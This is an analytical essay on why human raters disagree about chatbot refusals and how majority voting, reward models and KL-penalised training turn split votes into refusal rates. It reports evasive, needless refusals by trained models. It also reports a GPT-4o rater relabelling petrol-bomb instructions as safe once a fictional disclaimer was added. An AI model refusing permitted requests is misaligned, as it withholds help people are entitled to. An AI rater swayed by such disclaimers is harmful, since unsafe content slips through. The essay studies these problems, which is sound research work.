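*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports repeated votes, but not on refusals. Participants compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten people judged 75 of the pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases.

| First preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
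| --- | --- | --- |
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences seem to last better than slight ones, which supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to require at least one preference that is more than slight. But with so few pairs, a difference this large could be due to chance.

Some of the other 32% were probably ties rather than switches to the opposite response. Participants could call the responses about the same, and a tie on the second occasion seems to count as disagreement. Ties made up 18% of judgments in the main study. If they were equally common in the repeats, only about 14% of the repeated votes were reversals.

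If every rater has a usual choice and makes it 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A panel of four people with the same usual choice would then still split on 59% of pairs. Under the same assumption, leaving out ties raises agreement to about 83% and lowers the share of split pairs to about a third. If votes on refusals are this unstable, much of the disagreement on comply-versus-refuse pairs could come from people who usually want the same thing.

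That is a big assumption. Participants knew their own queries and circumstances, which might make their choices more stable than those of a paid rater judging a stranger's request. But the researchers picked pairs in which personal information made a large difference, and people may have no settled view on how much of it they want in an answer. The study also can't show whether stable preferences differ between raters, because each participant judged a different set of pairs.

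Other judgments can be much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and judged some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. But similarity is easier to judge than overall quality, and a one-point change could turn a slight preference into a tie.

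Some instability may come from the way people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Raters often skipped the later parts of responses, so they might see a warning at the end of a hedged response on one occasion and miss it on another. Raters who reread a response tended to agree more with others. Longer reading times went with less agreement, perhaps because people hesitate over close decisions, but the experiment had no repeated votes to test that.

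A fairly simple experiment, so far missing for refusals, would have raters judge the same comply-versus-refuse pairs twice, a week or two apart, with the order of the responses reversed. If raters agreed with themselves much more often than with each other, their disagreements would mostly reflect stable differences between people. Those differences might still come from different readings of the instructions rather than different attitudes to harm.

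## How raters read the guidelines on refusing

Suppose a developer shows four raters the pet question and asks them to choose the response that is "more helpful and harmless". The first rater prioritizes harmlessness and votes for the response that rejects physical discipline. The second prioritizes helpfulness and votes for the list of methods. The third also prioritizes helpfulness, but he votes for the rejection because he thinks that correcting the premise fully answers the question. The fourth is angry at the user because she assumes he beats his dog, and she votes for the rejection to rebuke him. The panel splits three to one, and would probably do so again a week later, even if all four care equally about animals.

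Since repeating the question doesn't reveal these differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend investigating how raters interpret the criteria, or testing for differential item functioning, which means looking for items that people with similar overall scores answer differently. For example, two raters may each mark 30% of responses as unsafe, but only one may object whenever a chatbot changes the subject.

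Oesterling and colleagues look for such patterns in raters' existing labels. Asking raters for their reasons instead would take more of their time, and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision.

### Sixteen questions behind each DICES label

Their human data comes from the DICES dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built to study how safety judgments vary between people. For each of the 350 conversations, raters answered yes, no or unsure to 16 questions covering harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations.

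Raters gave no overall verdict, so the researchers counted a rating as unsafe if it included at least one "yes". This made 33% of ratings unsafe, just over 60% safe and 6% unsure. The method is sensitive to slips. A rater who considers a response safe but has a 2% chance of clicking "yes" by mistake on each of the 16 questions would produce an unsafe rating 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28).

The wording of the questions may also have confused raters. The interface highlighted the chatbot's last response as the part to assess, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as checking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content or bias. If raters saw similar wording, some could reasonably have judged the whole exchange. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models simulate human answers, uses a clearer question for a related set of 990 conversations, asking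 only about the last chatbot response. But that question was probably written for the benchmark, because the overall DICES ratings were calculated from separate answers.

### From labels to rules

Oesterling and colleagues drew up 54 concepts for DICES. Some describe topics, such as self-harm or false claims, and others describe what the user or chatbot does, such as "model: changing the subject". A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then marked which concepts appeared in each conversation. It was supposed to record only facts, such as that someone mentions a weapon, and not whether the mention is harmful. Any difference in how raters judge the mention should then show up in the next step.

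In that step, an algorithm looked for combinations of concepts that predicted each rater's unsafe labels. A rater's rules might take this form:

unsafe if (false claim AND chatbot changes the subject) OR (self-harm AND chatbot asks a follow-up question)

If no combination applies, the prediction is "safe". The researchers also fitted a logistic version, in which every concept present adds to the probability of an unsafe label:

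P(unsafe) = logistic(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …), with every w ≥ 0

Here *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, *w* is the concept's weight, and *b* is the starting point. The weights can't be negative, so no concept can make a response look safer.

Finally, they fitted rules to labels from Google's safety experts, which served as the gold standard, and compared these rules with those fitted to the raters' labels. A rule that predicts a rater's labels but not the experts' may indicate that the rater reads the guidelines differently from the experts.

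### How well the rules fit

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as raters before applying it to people. They used 483 concepts derived from BeaverTails, a public dataset of requests and responses with safety labels. To produce these concepts, they had GPT-4o list words and phrases relevant to safety, then merged similar ones, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". They also fitted rules to the human labels in BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard tool.

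| Whose labels | Dataset | Accuracy, logistic version | Accuracy, rules | Unsafe labels that the rules caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five model raters | BeaverTails | 73–82% | 71–83% | 47–78% |
| Five model raters | WildGuardMix | 74–79% | 76–80% | 48–62% |
| Human labels | BeaverTails | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Human labels | WildGuardMix | 76% | 77% | 62% |
| Individual human raters | DICES | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

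The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80% for model raters, but only 5 of the 20 model-rater results exceed 80%. The high accuracy on human labels in BeaverTails may be partly due to the subject, because the researchers used only the drugs and weapons category, where a few words reveal a lot. The missing figures in the last row matter most because all the findings about individual people depend on those fits. With 54 concepts and only 350 conversations per rater, an algorithm can easily find a combination of concepts that matches a few labels by chance.

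The method did pass a test in which the researchers planted the differences themselves. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered both policies. That is encouraging, but weapons and drugs are easy to recognise in a text, and it is harder to detect that a rater finds a chatbot's change of subject too polite.

### Three departures from the expert labels

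Some DICES raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly. The same mistake may affect gold-standard labels. In one WildGuardMix exchange, a user asks for a story about the private life of Madonna's Pilates trainer, and the model replies that it cannot create content that violates privacy. Oesterling and colleagues list the human label as "unsafe", although the refusal seems harmless. The raters may have judged the request instead of the reply, or their table may show the request's label by mistake.

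Other DICES raters objected when the chatbot deflected by changing the subject without refusing or correcting the user. They seem to have thought that letting a harmful remark pass implied accepting it. The experts labelled such responses safe. Oesterling and colleagues think the raters' objection was reasonable, because the guidelines left it unclear whether a deflection was good enough.

A third pattern was that some raters considered the chatbots' follow-up questions harmful, especially if they encouraged the user to keep talking about something controversial. DICES chatbots often responded to provocation with friendly confusion or a request for clarification, and the experts accepted these responses.

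Raters may have reached both judgments by applying the guidelines literally. Aroyo and colleagues describe one of the 16 questions as covering "engaging in or downplaying any controversial topic". Asking a follow-up question about a controversial topic is arguably engaging in it, and changing the subject is arguably downplaying it. Oesterling and colleagues fitted their rules to the overall labels, so we can't tell from the rules which question raters answered "yes". DICES includes the separate answers, so this would be easy to check.

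All three patterns involve raters who were stricter than the experts. The method was bound to find such raters, because the rules can only predict "unsafe" and the researchers looked for rules that individual raters had and the experts lacked. But when the majority of raters disagreed with the experts, the experts were usually stricter. Aroyo and colleagues report that the majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30% of conversations (about 105), and the reverse happened on 4% (about 14). Looking for rules that the experts had and the raters lacked might explain more of the disagreement.

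Some individual rules may also reflect careless rating. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from their analysis, for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues seem to have kept all 123.

### Differences between groups of raters

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority label within groups defined by age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. In one conversation, a user claimed the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while raters from Generation X or older were more likely to accept it. The rule that distinguished the millennials combined a false claim, a kind chatbot and a change of subject.

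College-educated raters objected to a response about drinking tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less considered it safe. The rule is less convincing here because it includes coordinated misinformation and a chatbot that refuses to answer, neither of which fits advice about tea. Either the language model marked the wrong concepts or the rule matched the conversation by accident.

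As a check, the researchers counted how often a group's distinctive rules applied to conversations that it labelled unsafe and another group labelled safe. They often did, but the count apparently used the same conversations as the fitting, which makes it weaker evidence. The groups were also small. DICES had 36 millennials and 31 people from Generation X or older, so a few votes could change a group's majority. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education causes the differences, and they warn against using group patterns to predict an individual's decisions.

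### Three causes and their remedies

The table matches Oesterling and colleagues' three causes of disagreement, and the remedy for each, with examples from DICES.

| Cause | Example from DICES | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational failure: raters misunderstand the task or carry it out badly | Judging the user instead of the chatbot | Train raters better and check their work |
| Policy ambiguity: the wording allows several readings | Disagreeing about whether a deflection is adequate | Rewrite the guidelines to cover the case |
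| Value pluralism: raters hold different views about harm | Disagreeing about how to treat someone who believes in a flat Earth | Deliberate about how to accommodate the different views |

The flat Earth conversation could equally be an example of ambiguity, because the raters also disagreed about a deflection. A developer could clarify the wording by adding "Changing the subject is an acceptable response to a false claim." But that would also decide whether a chatbot owes people a correction, which is a question about values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Their example is a principle from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, about encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Nobody can make that phrase precise without deciding whose understanding of freedom or equality should count.

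The overlap weakens the distinction, but it is still useful. The instruction "Judge only the last response" doesn't depend on a view about harm, so a developer can add it without consulting anyone. A sentence about deflections needs more thought, and one that ranks harmlessness above helpfulness needs even more.

### From safe or unsafe to better or worse

DICES raters labelled single responses rather than comparing pairs, so the three patterns may not carry over to votes on refusals. Judging the wrong target probably distorts comparisons less. Both responses answer the same request, so a rater who penalises an exchange because the user was rude will penalise both equally. Her anger could still affect her vote by changing what she wants from a response, as it does for the fourth rater of the pet question.

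Disagreement about whether deflections are safe could matter more. If one response fully complies and the other changes the subject, a rater who considers the deflection safe may choose it out of caution. An equally cautious rater may consider both responses unsafe and choose the compliant one because it is at least useful. They would vote differently even though neither wants the model to help.

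Raters in DICES also had no way to object to excessive caution. Someone who thought a refusal was silly could only label it safe. A cautious rater and one who hates needless refusals could therefore give the same refusal the same label, but disagree when asked to choose between it and a helpful response.

Disclaimers create a similar problem, at least for model raters. Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o edit unsafe responses to see whether a rater would change its label. In one case, GPT-4o left instructions for a petrol bomb intact and added a note that the description was fictional. GPT-4o, which was also the rater, then changed its label from unsafe to safe. If guidelines don't mention disclaimers, each rater has to decide whether a disclaimer should affect the label.

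### What Anthropic and Meta asked raters to do

The best-documented instructions are several years old. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined, hoping that raters' varied intuitions would make the data as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That variety may have been limited, because about 20 raters had produced roughly 80% of the data when the team vetted them.

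Raters at Anthropic judged helpfulness and harm in separate tasks. In one, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response, and training treated the other response as the preferred one. The same pair of responses could easily get opposite labels from the two tasks, even if the raters agreed about everything. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of labels did conflict.

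The researchers also compared some of the raters' choices with their own, and the two matched only about 63% of the time. They had already dropped comparisons in which a rater chose the weakest available preference, so indifference doesn't fully explain the low agreement. But the sample of about 320 comparisons may have been unusually difficult.

Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, attributed evasive answers such as "I can't answer that" to the earlier instructions. A rater who considers only harm has no reason to reject a bare refusal. For new tests comparing models, the researchers asked raters to prefer the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful response over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless.

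The gap in harmlessness scores between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller under the new instruction than in the April paper, probably because raters now penalised the second model for evasion. But Anthropic had also switched from raters on Upwork and Mechanical Turk to raters from Surge AI, so the new instruction may not explain the whole change. Anthropic used the new instruction only for these tests and kept the older preference labels for training.

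According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta instructed the people who wrote example responses for its model to put harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a response that was "problematic in any way". They wrote responses rather than comparing them, but the same rule would decide many comparisons. The table applies all four instructions to the pet question.

| Instruction | Likely result for the pet question |
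| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April 2022: choose the more helpful and honest response | The list of methods, unless the rater thinks the rejection is better advice |
| Anthropic, April 2022: choose the more harmful response | The rater picks the list, so the rejection becomes the preferred response |
| Anthropic, December 2022: choose the less evasive response if both are similarly harmless | Depends on whether the rater thinks the list is about as harmless as the rejection |
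| Meta, 2023: put harmlessness first if a response could be problematic | The writer withholds the methods |

The December instruction is the most sophisticated of the four, but it may also allow the most disagreement over borderline requests. The helpful response to such a request is often slightly riskier than the refusal, so each rater has to decide how much riskier it can be and still count as "similarly harmless".

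### Detailed guidelines can go too far

Developers now also publish long documents about how their models should behave. Oesterling and colleagues mention OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A rater given one of these documents would still have to work out which of two responses fits it better, because the documents aren't written as instructions for comparing responses.

More detailed guidelines won't necessarily help. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend small pilot studies to find out whether clearer instructions would resolve a disagreement or the answer depends on personal judgment. They warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. They repeat a cautionary example from earlier work, in which UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters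 did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A guideline for refusals could fail in the same way. If raters had to prefer a refusal whenever a request mentioned hitting, they would agree on refusing the pet question, but also on refusing a harmless question about how to hit a tennis ball. Kraus and Kroll would rather rely on people's ordinary understanding of such concepts and accept that reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

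### Rewriting the guidelines and asking again

Oesterling and colleagues leave testing whether a revised policy changes how often raters agree to future work. For refusals, researchers could ask a large group of raters to judge pairs of responses, one complying and one refusing, and to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. In the second round, a random third would keep the original guidelines. Another third would get a neutral clarification, such as "Judge the responses and not the user." The rest would get a ranking of priorities, such as "Prefer the less harmful response, even if it is less helpful."

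The group with unchanged guidelines is needed because some votes will change even without new guidelines. The next table shows what would happen in the three versions of the invented pool if raters with fixed views ignored the new ranking, undecided raters kept voting at random, and everyone in the third pool followed the ranking.

| Pool | Votes that change under the old guidelines | Votes that change under the ranking | Vote for the refusal under the ranking |
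| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed views | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Undecided raters | 47% | 47% | 62% |
| Different readings of the guidelines | 0% | 38% | 100% |

The undecided pool has the most changed votes, but the changes cancel out and the refusal still gets 62% of the vote. Researchers should therefore measure the net shift in votes and compare it with the net shift in the group that had the old guidelines.

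They should also include pairs on which raters agreed the first time. If they retested only the pairs that split the raters, some of those disagreements would disappear by chance. In the undecided pool, a panel of four that split once has a 17% chance of being unanimous the next time. If each rater instead chose the refusal nine times out of ten, that chance would be 66%, and a rewrite that had no effect would seem to resolve two-thirds of the splits.

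Disagreements that disappeared after the neutral clarification would probably have come from misunderstandings of the task. The effect of the ranking is harder to interpret, because paid raters may follow a rule they disagree with. Researchers could give a fourth group the opposite ranking, with helpfulness first. If the refusal won 95% of votes under one ranking and 10% under the other, the votes would mostly reflect the instructions, whereas results of 65% and 58% would mostly reflect the raters' own views.

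It would also help to ask raters afterwards what they personally think the model should do. Suppose 95% voted for the refusal under the harm-first guidelines, but only 62% of the same people thought the model should refuse. The new wording would have removed most of the disagreement from the votes without changing what the raters believed.

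## What majority votes and reward models do with a split vote

The developer has to turn a vote of 62% to 38% into training data, whatever caused the split. A developer might have 1,000 borderline requests like the invented one, each with a refusal and a full compliance, and ask a new panel from the same pool to judge each pair. The developer could then train a reward model on every vote, on each panel's majority label, or only on the pairs that raters agreed about. These options can produce very different scores from the same raters' views.

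### From votes to a score gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers the refusal is logistic(*d*), where *d* is the refusal's score minus the score of the full compliance. If a share *p* of the labels favours the refusal, training tries to minimise

loss = −*p* ln(logistic(*d*)) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − logistic(*d*))

The loss is lowest when logistic(*d*) equals *p*, so that the predicted share matches the actual one. Solving for the gap gives

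*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With every vote in the training data, *p* is 0.62 and the gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.

Majority voting raises *p* before training begins. The refusal is labeled as preferred when at least three of five raters prefer it, which has a probability of 0.62⁵ + 5 × 0.62⁴ × 0.38 + 10 × 0.62³ × 0.38², or about 72%. The gap therefore grows to 0.93. The table gives the results for several rules.

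| Training labels | Pairs kept | Labels for the refusal | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every vote, or one random vote per pair | 100% | 62% | 0.49 |
| Majority of three raters | 100% | 68% | 0.74 |
| Majority of five raters | 100% | 72% | 0.93 |
| Majority of four raters, two-to-two pairs dropped | 67% | 76% | 1.18 |
| Unanimous panels of three only | 29% | 81% | 1.47 |

A developer who collects one vote per pair gets the same gap, on average, as one who trains on all the votes. Keeping only the majority label from five raters exaggerates the pool's preference, and larger panels exaggerate it more. With 101 raters per pair, the refusal would get more than 99% of the majority labels and the gap would be about 5. That is fine if the developer only wants to know which response most people prefer, but the gap no longer shows how many disagree.

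These figures depend on having many similar pairs. If the training data contained only one such pair, with one majority label, the gap would keep growing past 0.49 until other pairs or limits on the training stopped it. The figures also assume that raters vote independently. If everyone on a panel always voted alike, the refusal would win only 62% of the majority labels.

Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and others on all votes. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the majority-label model gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the all-votes model. The difference was smaller in HelpSteer2 (0.75 and 0.72). On diverging pairs, both kinds of model favoured one response about as strongly as they did when raters agreed.

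### From a score gap to a refusal rate

The next step is to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a model that chases high scores without limit tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the standard objective in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*:

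maximise: expected score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / β)

For two responses, this multiplies the starting odds of a refusal by exp(*d*/β). If the starting model refuses half the time and the gap *d* is 0.49, a β of 1 gives odds of 1.63 to 1, so the trained model refuses 62% of the time. With a β of 0.1, the odds are about 134 to 1, and it refuses 99% of the time.

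| Starting refusal rate | β | Refusal rate after training on all votes | Refusal rate after training on majority labels from panels of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 62% | 72% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 73% | 86% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 1 | 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 23% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 94% | Over 99% |

The refusal rate in the top row matches the vote only because the model starts at 50% and β is 1. A model that starts by refusing 10% of the time ends at 15% with the same β, even though most raters preferred the refusal. Xiao and colleagues point out that the penalty passes on the starting model's bias even if the reward model is perfect. Without the penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to make the model give the majority's response every time. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". Direct preference optimization is designed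 to reach the same policy, so it has the same problem.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a reward for varied responses, which would make the model refuse 62% of the time regardless of how often it refused at the start. They tested a version of the method on two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and the distance between the models' responses and the reward model's preferences fell by 29% and 41%. But the method matches the language model to the reward model rather than to the raters, so if the developer had trained the reward model on majority labels from panels of five, the language model would refuse 72% of the time.

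A model probably also should not refuse the same request 62% of the time. It is fine for a model to recommend coffee on some days and tea on others, but a user who made such a borderline request three times would have a 76% chance of getting an answer at least once (1 − 0.62³). Cautious raters would get little of the protection they voted for, and permissive raters would still face pointless refusals.

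The calculation shows how a modest preference among raters can become near-certain behaviour without any error in the votes, but it is too simple to forecast a real model's refusal rate. A real model can also hedge or partly comply, its reward model has to fit thousands of different requests with one set of parameters, and training may stop before it reaches the best policy.

### The same gap from different views

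When 62% of votes favor the refusal, the Bradley-Terry model produces a reward gap of 0.49 whether the raters form two stable camps or are each undecided, because it depends only on the total votes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the preferences of a "mythical" user. In the divided pool, no rater has a 62% chance of preferring the refusal.

The gap doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to people either. Suppose the 62% would find the refusal better by one point on some scale of benefit, while the 38% really need the answer and would find full compliance better by three points. Full compliance would then be better on average by 0.52 points. If the strengths were reversed, the votes and the gap would be the same, but the refusal would be better on average by 1.48 points.

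Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that even unlimited votes can't always show which response is better on average. They give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it.

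Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average benefit can be lost in the worst case when each rater compares only one pair of responses. They assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that raters make random mistakes, especially on close decisions. If a rater picks the better response 99.3% of the time when the difference in benefit is as large as possible, there are cases in which no method achieves more than about 40% of the best average benefit. The loss on ordinary requests may be much smaller.

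Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response could help. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. If a developer weighted individual votes this way, and the 62% had slight preferences while the 38% had the strongest ones, the two sides' total weights would be 0.62 and 1.14. The gap would be about −0.61, in favour of full compliance. But Wang and colleagues weighted a single combined label for each pair, so the minority's strong preferences could be lost before the weighting. Weighting individual votes would also give more influence to people who habitually pick the ends of a scale.

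### Dropping the disputed pairs

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) leaves out many of the pairs that divided its raters. Three people rated each sample at first, and two more joined if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best, then removed about 10% of samples because those scores still differed by more than two points, although they recognised that people can disagree because of personal preferences as well as misunderstandings. Zhang and colleagues' 24% divergence rate includes pairs missing from this release.

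*HelpSteer2-Preference* applies a similar procedure to direct comparisons, which raters scored from −3 to 3 with no option for a tie. Suppose three raters score a pair −2, preferring the refusal, and two score it 2, preferring full compliance. The researchers would keep only the three matching votes, so the pair would look like a unanimous preference for the refusal. If only three people had judged it and voted −2, −2 and 2, the researchers would have dropped the pair because the votes were more than two points apart. A borderline request can therefore be dropped from the dataset or recorded as a clear case, depending on how many people judged it.

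The researchers also excluded slight disagreements, such as votes of −1, −1 and 1, because they considered an average close to zero a low-confidence preference that could add noise. They removed 22% of the data for this reason and 10% for wide disagreement. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 over the whole procedure, but removing disagreements raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate.

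There is a reasonable case for filtering. Some disagreements come from careless raters, and reward models trained on HelpSteer2 did very well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. But RewardBench has one correct choice for each pair, so it can't show whether a reward model has lost information about legitimate disagreements. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that filtering can exclude complex cases.

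Without the disputed pairs in its training data, a reward model scores responses to borderline requests by generalising from clear cases. Suppose the data include requests for help torturing animals, where every rater prefers the refusal, and ordinary questions about dog training, where every rater prefers an answer. The pet question resembles both. The model could score either the refusal or the answer much higher because of a word such as "discipline", without any influence from raters' opinions about that question.

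Some datasets also leave out many of the clear cases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered potentially unsafe requests and responses out of *HelpSteer3-Preference* before anyone rated them. They also excluded pairs with large disagreements, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. A developer who used only this dataset would have little evidence about when raters want a model to refuse because of possible harm.

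### Borda counts and other responses

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more than two responses to compare, ordinary preference learning can rank them differently from a majority vote. Their argument concerns "hidden context", anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is or how she reads the guidelines.

When raters disagree, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average share of the votes against the other responses. When training finishes, the model's predicted win rates for each response have the same total as its actual win rates. A response's predicted win rates rise with the score the model gives it, so a response that wins more votes on average must get a higher score, even if it loses to a particular rival.

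For example, suppose the invented request has a third response, a sloppy version of the full compliance. All raters prefer the full compliance to the sloppy version. The 62% who prefer refusing rank the refusal first, and the 38% who prefer complying rank it last.

| Response | Votes against the refusal | Votes against the good answer | Votes against the sloppy answer | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
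| Refusal | – | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Good answer | 38% | – | 100% | 69% |
| Sloppy answer | 38% | 0% | – | 19% |

The good answer now gets the highest score, although 62% of raters still prefer the refusal to it. If raters compare each pair of responses equally often, the fitted scores predict that the good answer would beat the refusal in about 55% of votes, rather than the actual 38%. Adding a rude refusal instead of a sloppy answer would make the polite refusal look more popular.

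Raters could exploit this by voting insincerely. If the 62% pretended to prefer the sloppy answer to the good one, the good answer's average would fall to 38% and the refusal would rank first again.

The theorem assumes that the reward model can give every response its own score and that raters compare all pairs equally often. Most datasets have only two responses per request, so this exact reversal can't occur within one request. A similar effect could still arise across requests, because reward models generalise. If a dataset contains many comparisons between good and bad answers, the reward model will give high scores to the qualities of good answers, and those scores may carry over to comparisons with refusals.

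A voting rule based on head-to-head contests would avoid the reversal. Gölz and colleagues study Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks the policy that does best against its strongest rival. Without a limit on how far the model can move, it would always choose the refusal here, because the refusal beats both answers by 62% to 38%. Among the methods they compare, Nash learning also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit. But when there are only two responses, it always picks the one the majority prefers, so it doesn't protect the 38%.

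Zhang and colleagues mention another policy, which is to refuse if any rater thinks the model should. In the invented pool, a panel of five would then produce a refusal 99% of the time. Even if only 10% of the pool preferred refusal, the figure would be 41%. The model's caution would depend heavily on panel size, and a single careless vote could cause a refusal.

### Mixing labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

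Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, to test the effect of hidden context. In the original data, the standard could be inferred from the request, because most requests in the harmlessness data were provocations. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the other standard. A harmful request could then have a label for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the reward model's input did not show which.

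They trained Llama-2-7B reward models on each kind of label separately and on the mixture. They then tested the models on ordinary requests and on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful.

| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response to ordinary requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
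| Ordinary | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained on mixed labels preferred the harmful response about a quarter of the time, roughly midway between the other two. The categorical model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and the researchers ranked responses by either the average of this distribution or its 1st percentile, a more cautious score. A helpful but harmful response tends to have a wide distribution because it rates well on one standard and badly on the other, which lowers its cautious score. Ranking by the cautious score instead of the average more than halved the rate at which the categorical model preferred harmful responses and didn't reduce its accuracy on ordinary requests.

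The experiment exaggerates the conflict in the original data because the researchers had to add conflict by relabelling. It may better represent borderline requests, where a reward model can't predict from the wording whether a given rater prioritized avoiding harm or being helpful. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't use them to train a language model.

### Soft labels, uncertain rewards and separate rewards

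A soft label replaces the winner with the share of votes. In the invented pair, the refusal would have a label of 0.62, and the reward gap would be 0.49, the same as when training on every vote. Soft labels are easy to use, but they require several votes per pair.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking a language model to imitate a group of raters when a dataset has only one vote per pair. The imitated votes set a margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. The margin is 1 if the imitated votes are unanimous, 0 if they are evenly divided, and 0.24 if they divide 62% to 38%. Applying the 0.24 margin to many similar pairs with one real vote each would raise the gap between the scores slightly, from 0.49 to about 0.55. The method distinguishes disputed pairs mainly by pushing the scores on clear pairs further apart.

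Padmakumar and colleagues tested the margin on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how ten others would vote. On requests with several acceptable answers, adding the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 25 pairs from HH-RLHF, the correlation stayed at 0.97, so the test provides no evidence that the margin helps with refusals.

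Variance-aware reward models, like the categorical one, estimate how much opinions of each response vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a simpler version that predicts an average score and a standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for the full compliance and 0.5 for the refusal. If the refusal wins 62% of the votes, its average score must be about 0.63 higher than the compliance's. Its cautious score is also higher, so a developer using either score would favour the refusal.

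But the same votes fit the opposite case, in which the refusal has the standard deviation of 2 because some raters find it sensible and others find it insulting. Its average score would still be 0.63 higher than full compliance's, but its cautious score would be far lower. A developer using the cautious score would then train the model to comply. The developer can't tell from votes on this pair alone which response people disagree about, so the result depends on how raters judged other responses.

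Zhang and colleagues improved on the simpler version by training it on ties and the strength of preferences as well as which response won. The improved model picked raters' preferred responses about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. It was somewhat better than chance at detecting diverging pairs, with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. That might be enough to choose pairs for extra votes, but the model would miss many disagreements.

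A developer can also fit separate rewards to different raters or groups. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user's choices. In the divided pool, 60% of raters choose the refusal with probability 0.9 and the other 40% with probability 0.2. The table shows what each method would learn if the developer knew which camp each of these raters belonged to or, for the undecided pool, sorted raters into two arbitrary groups.

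| Method | Gap in the divided pool | Gap in the undecided pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
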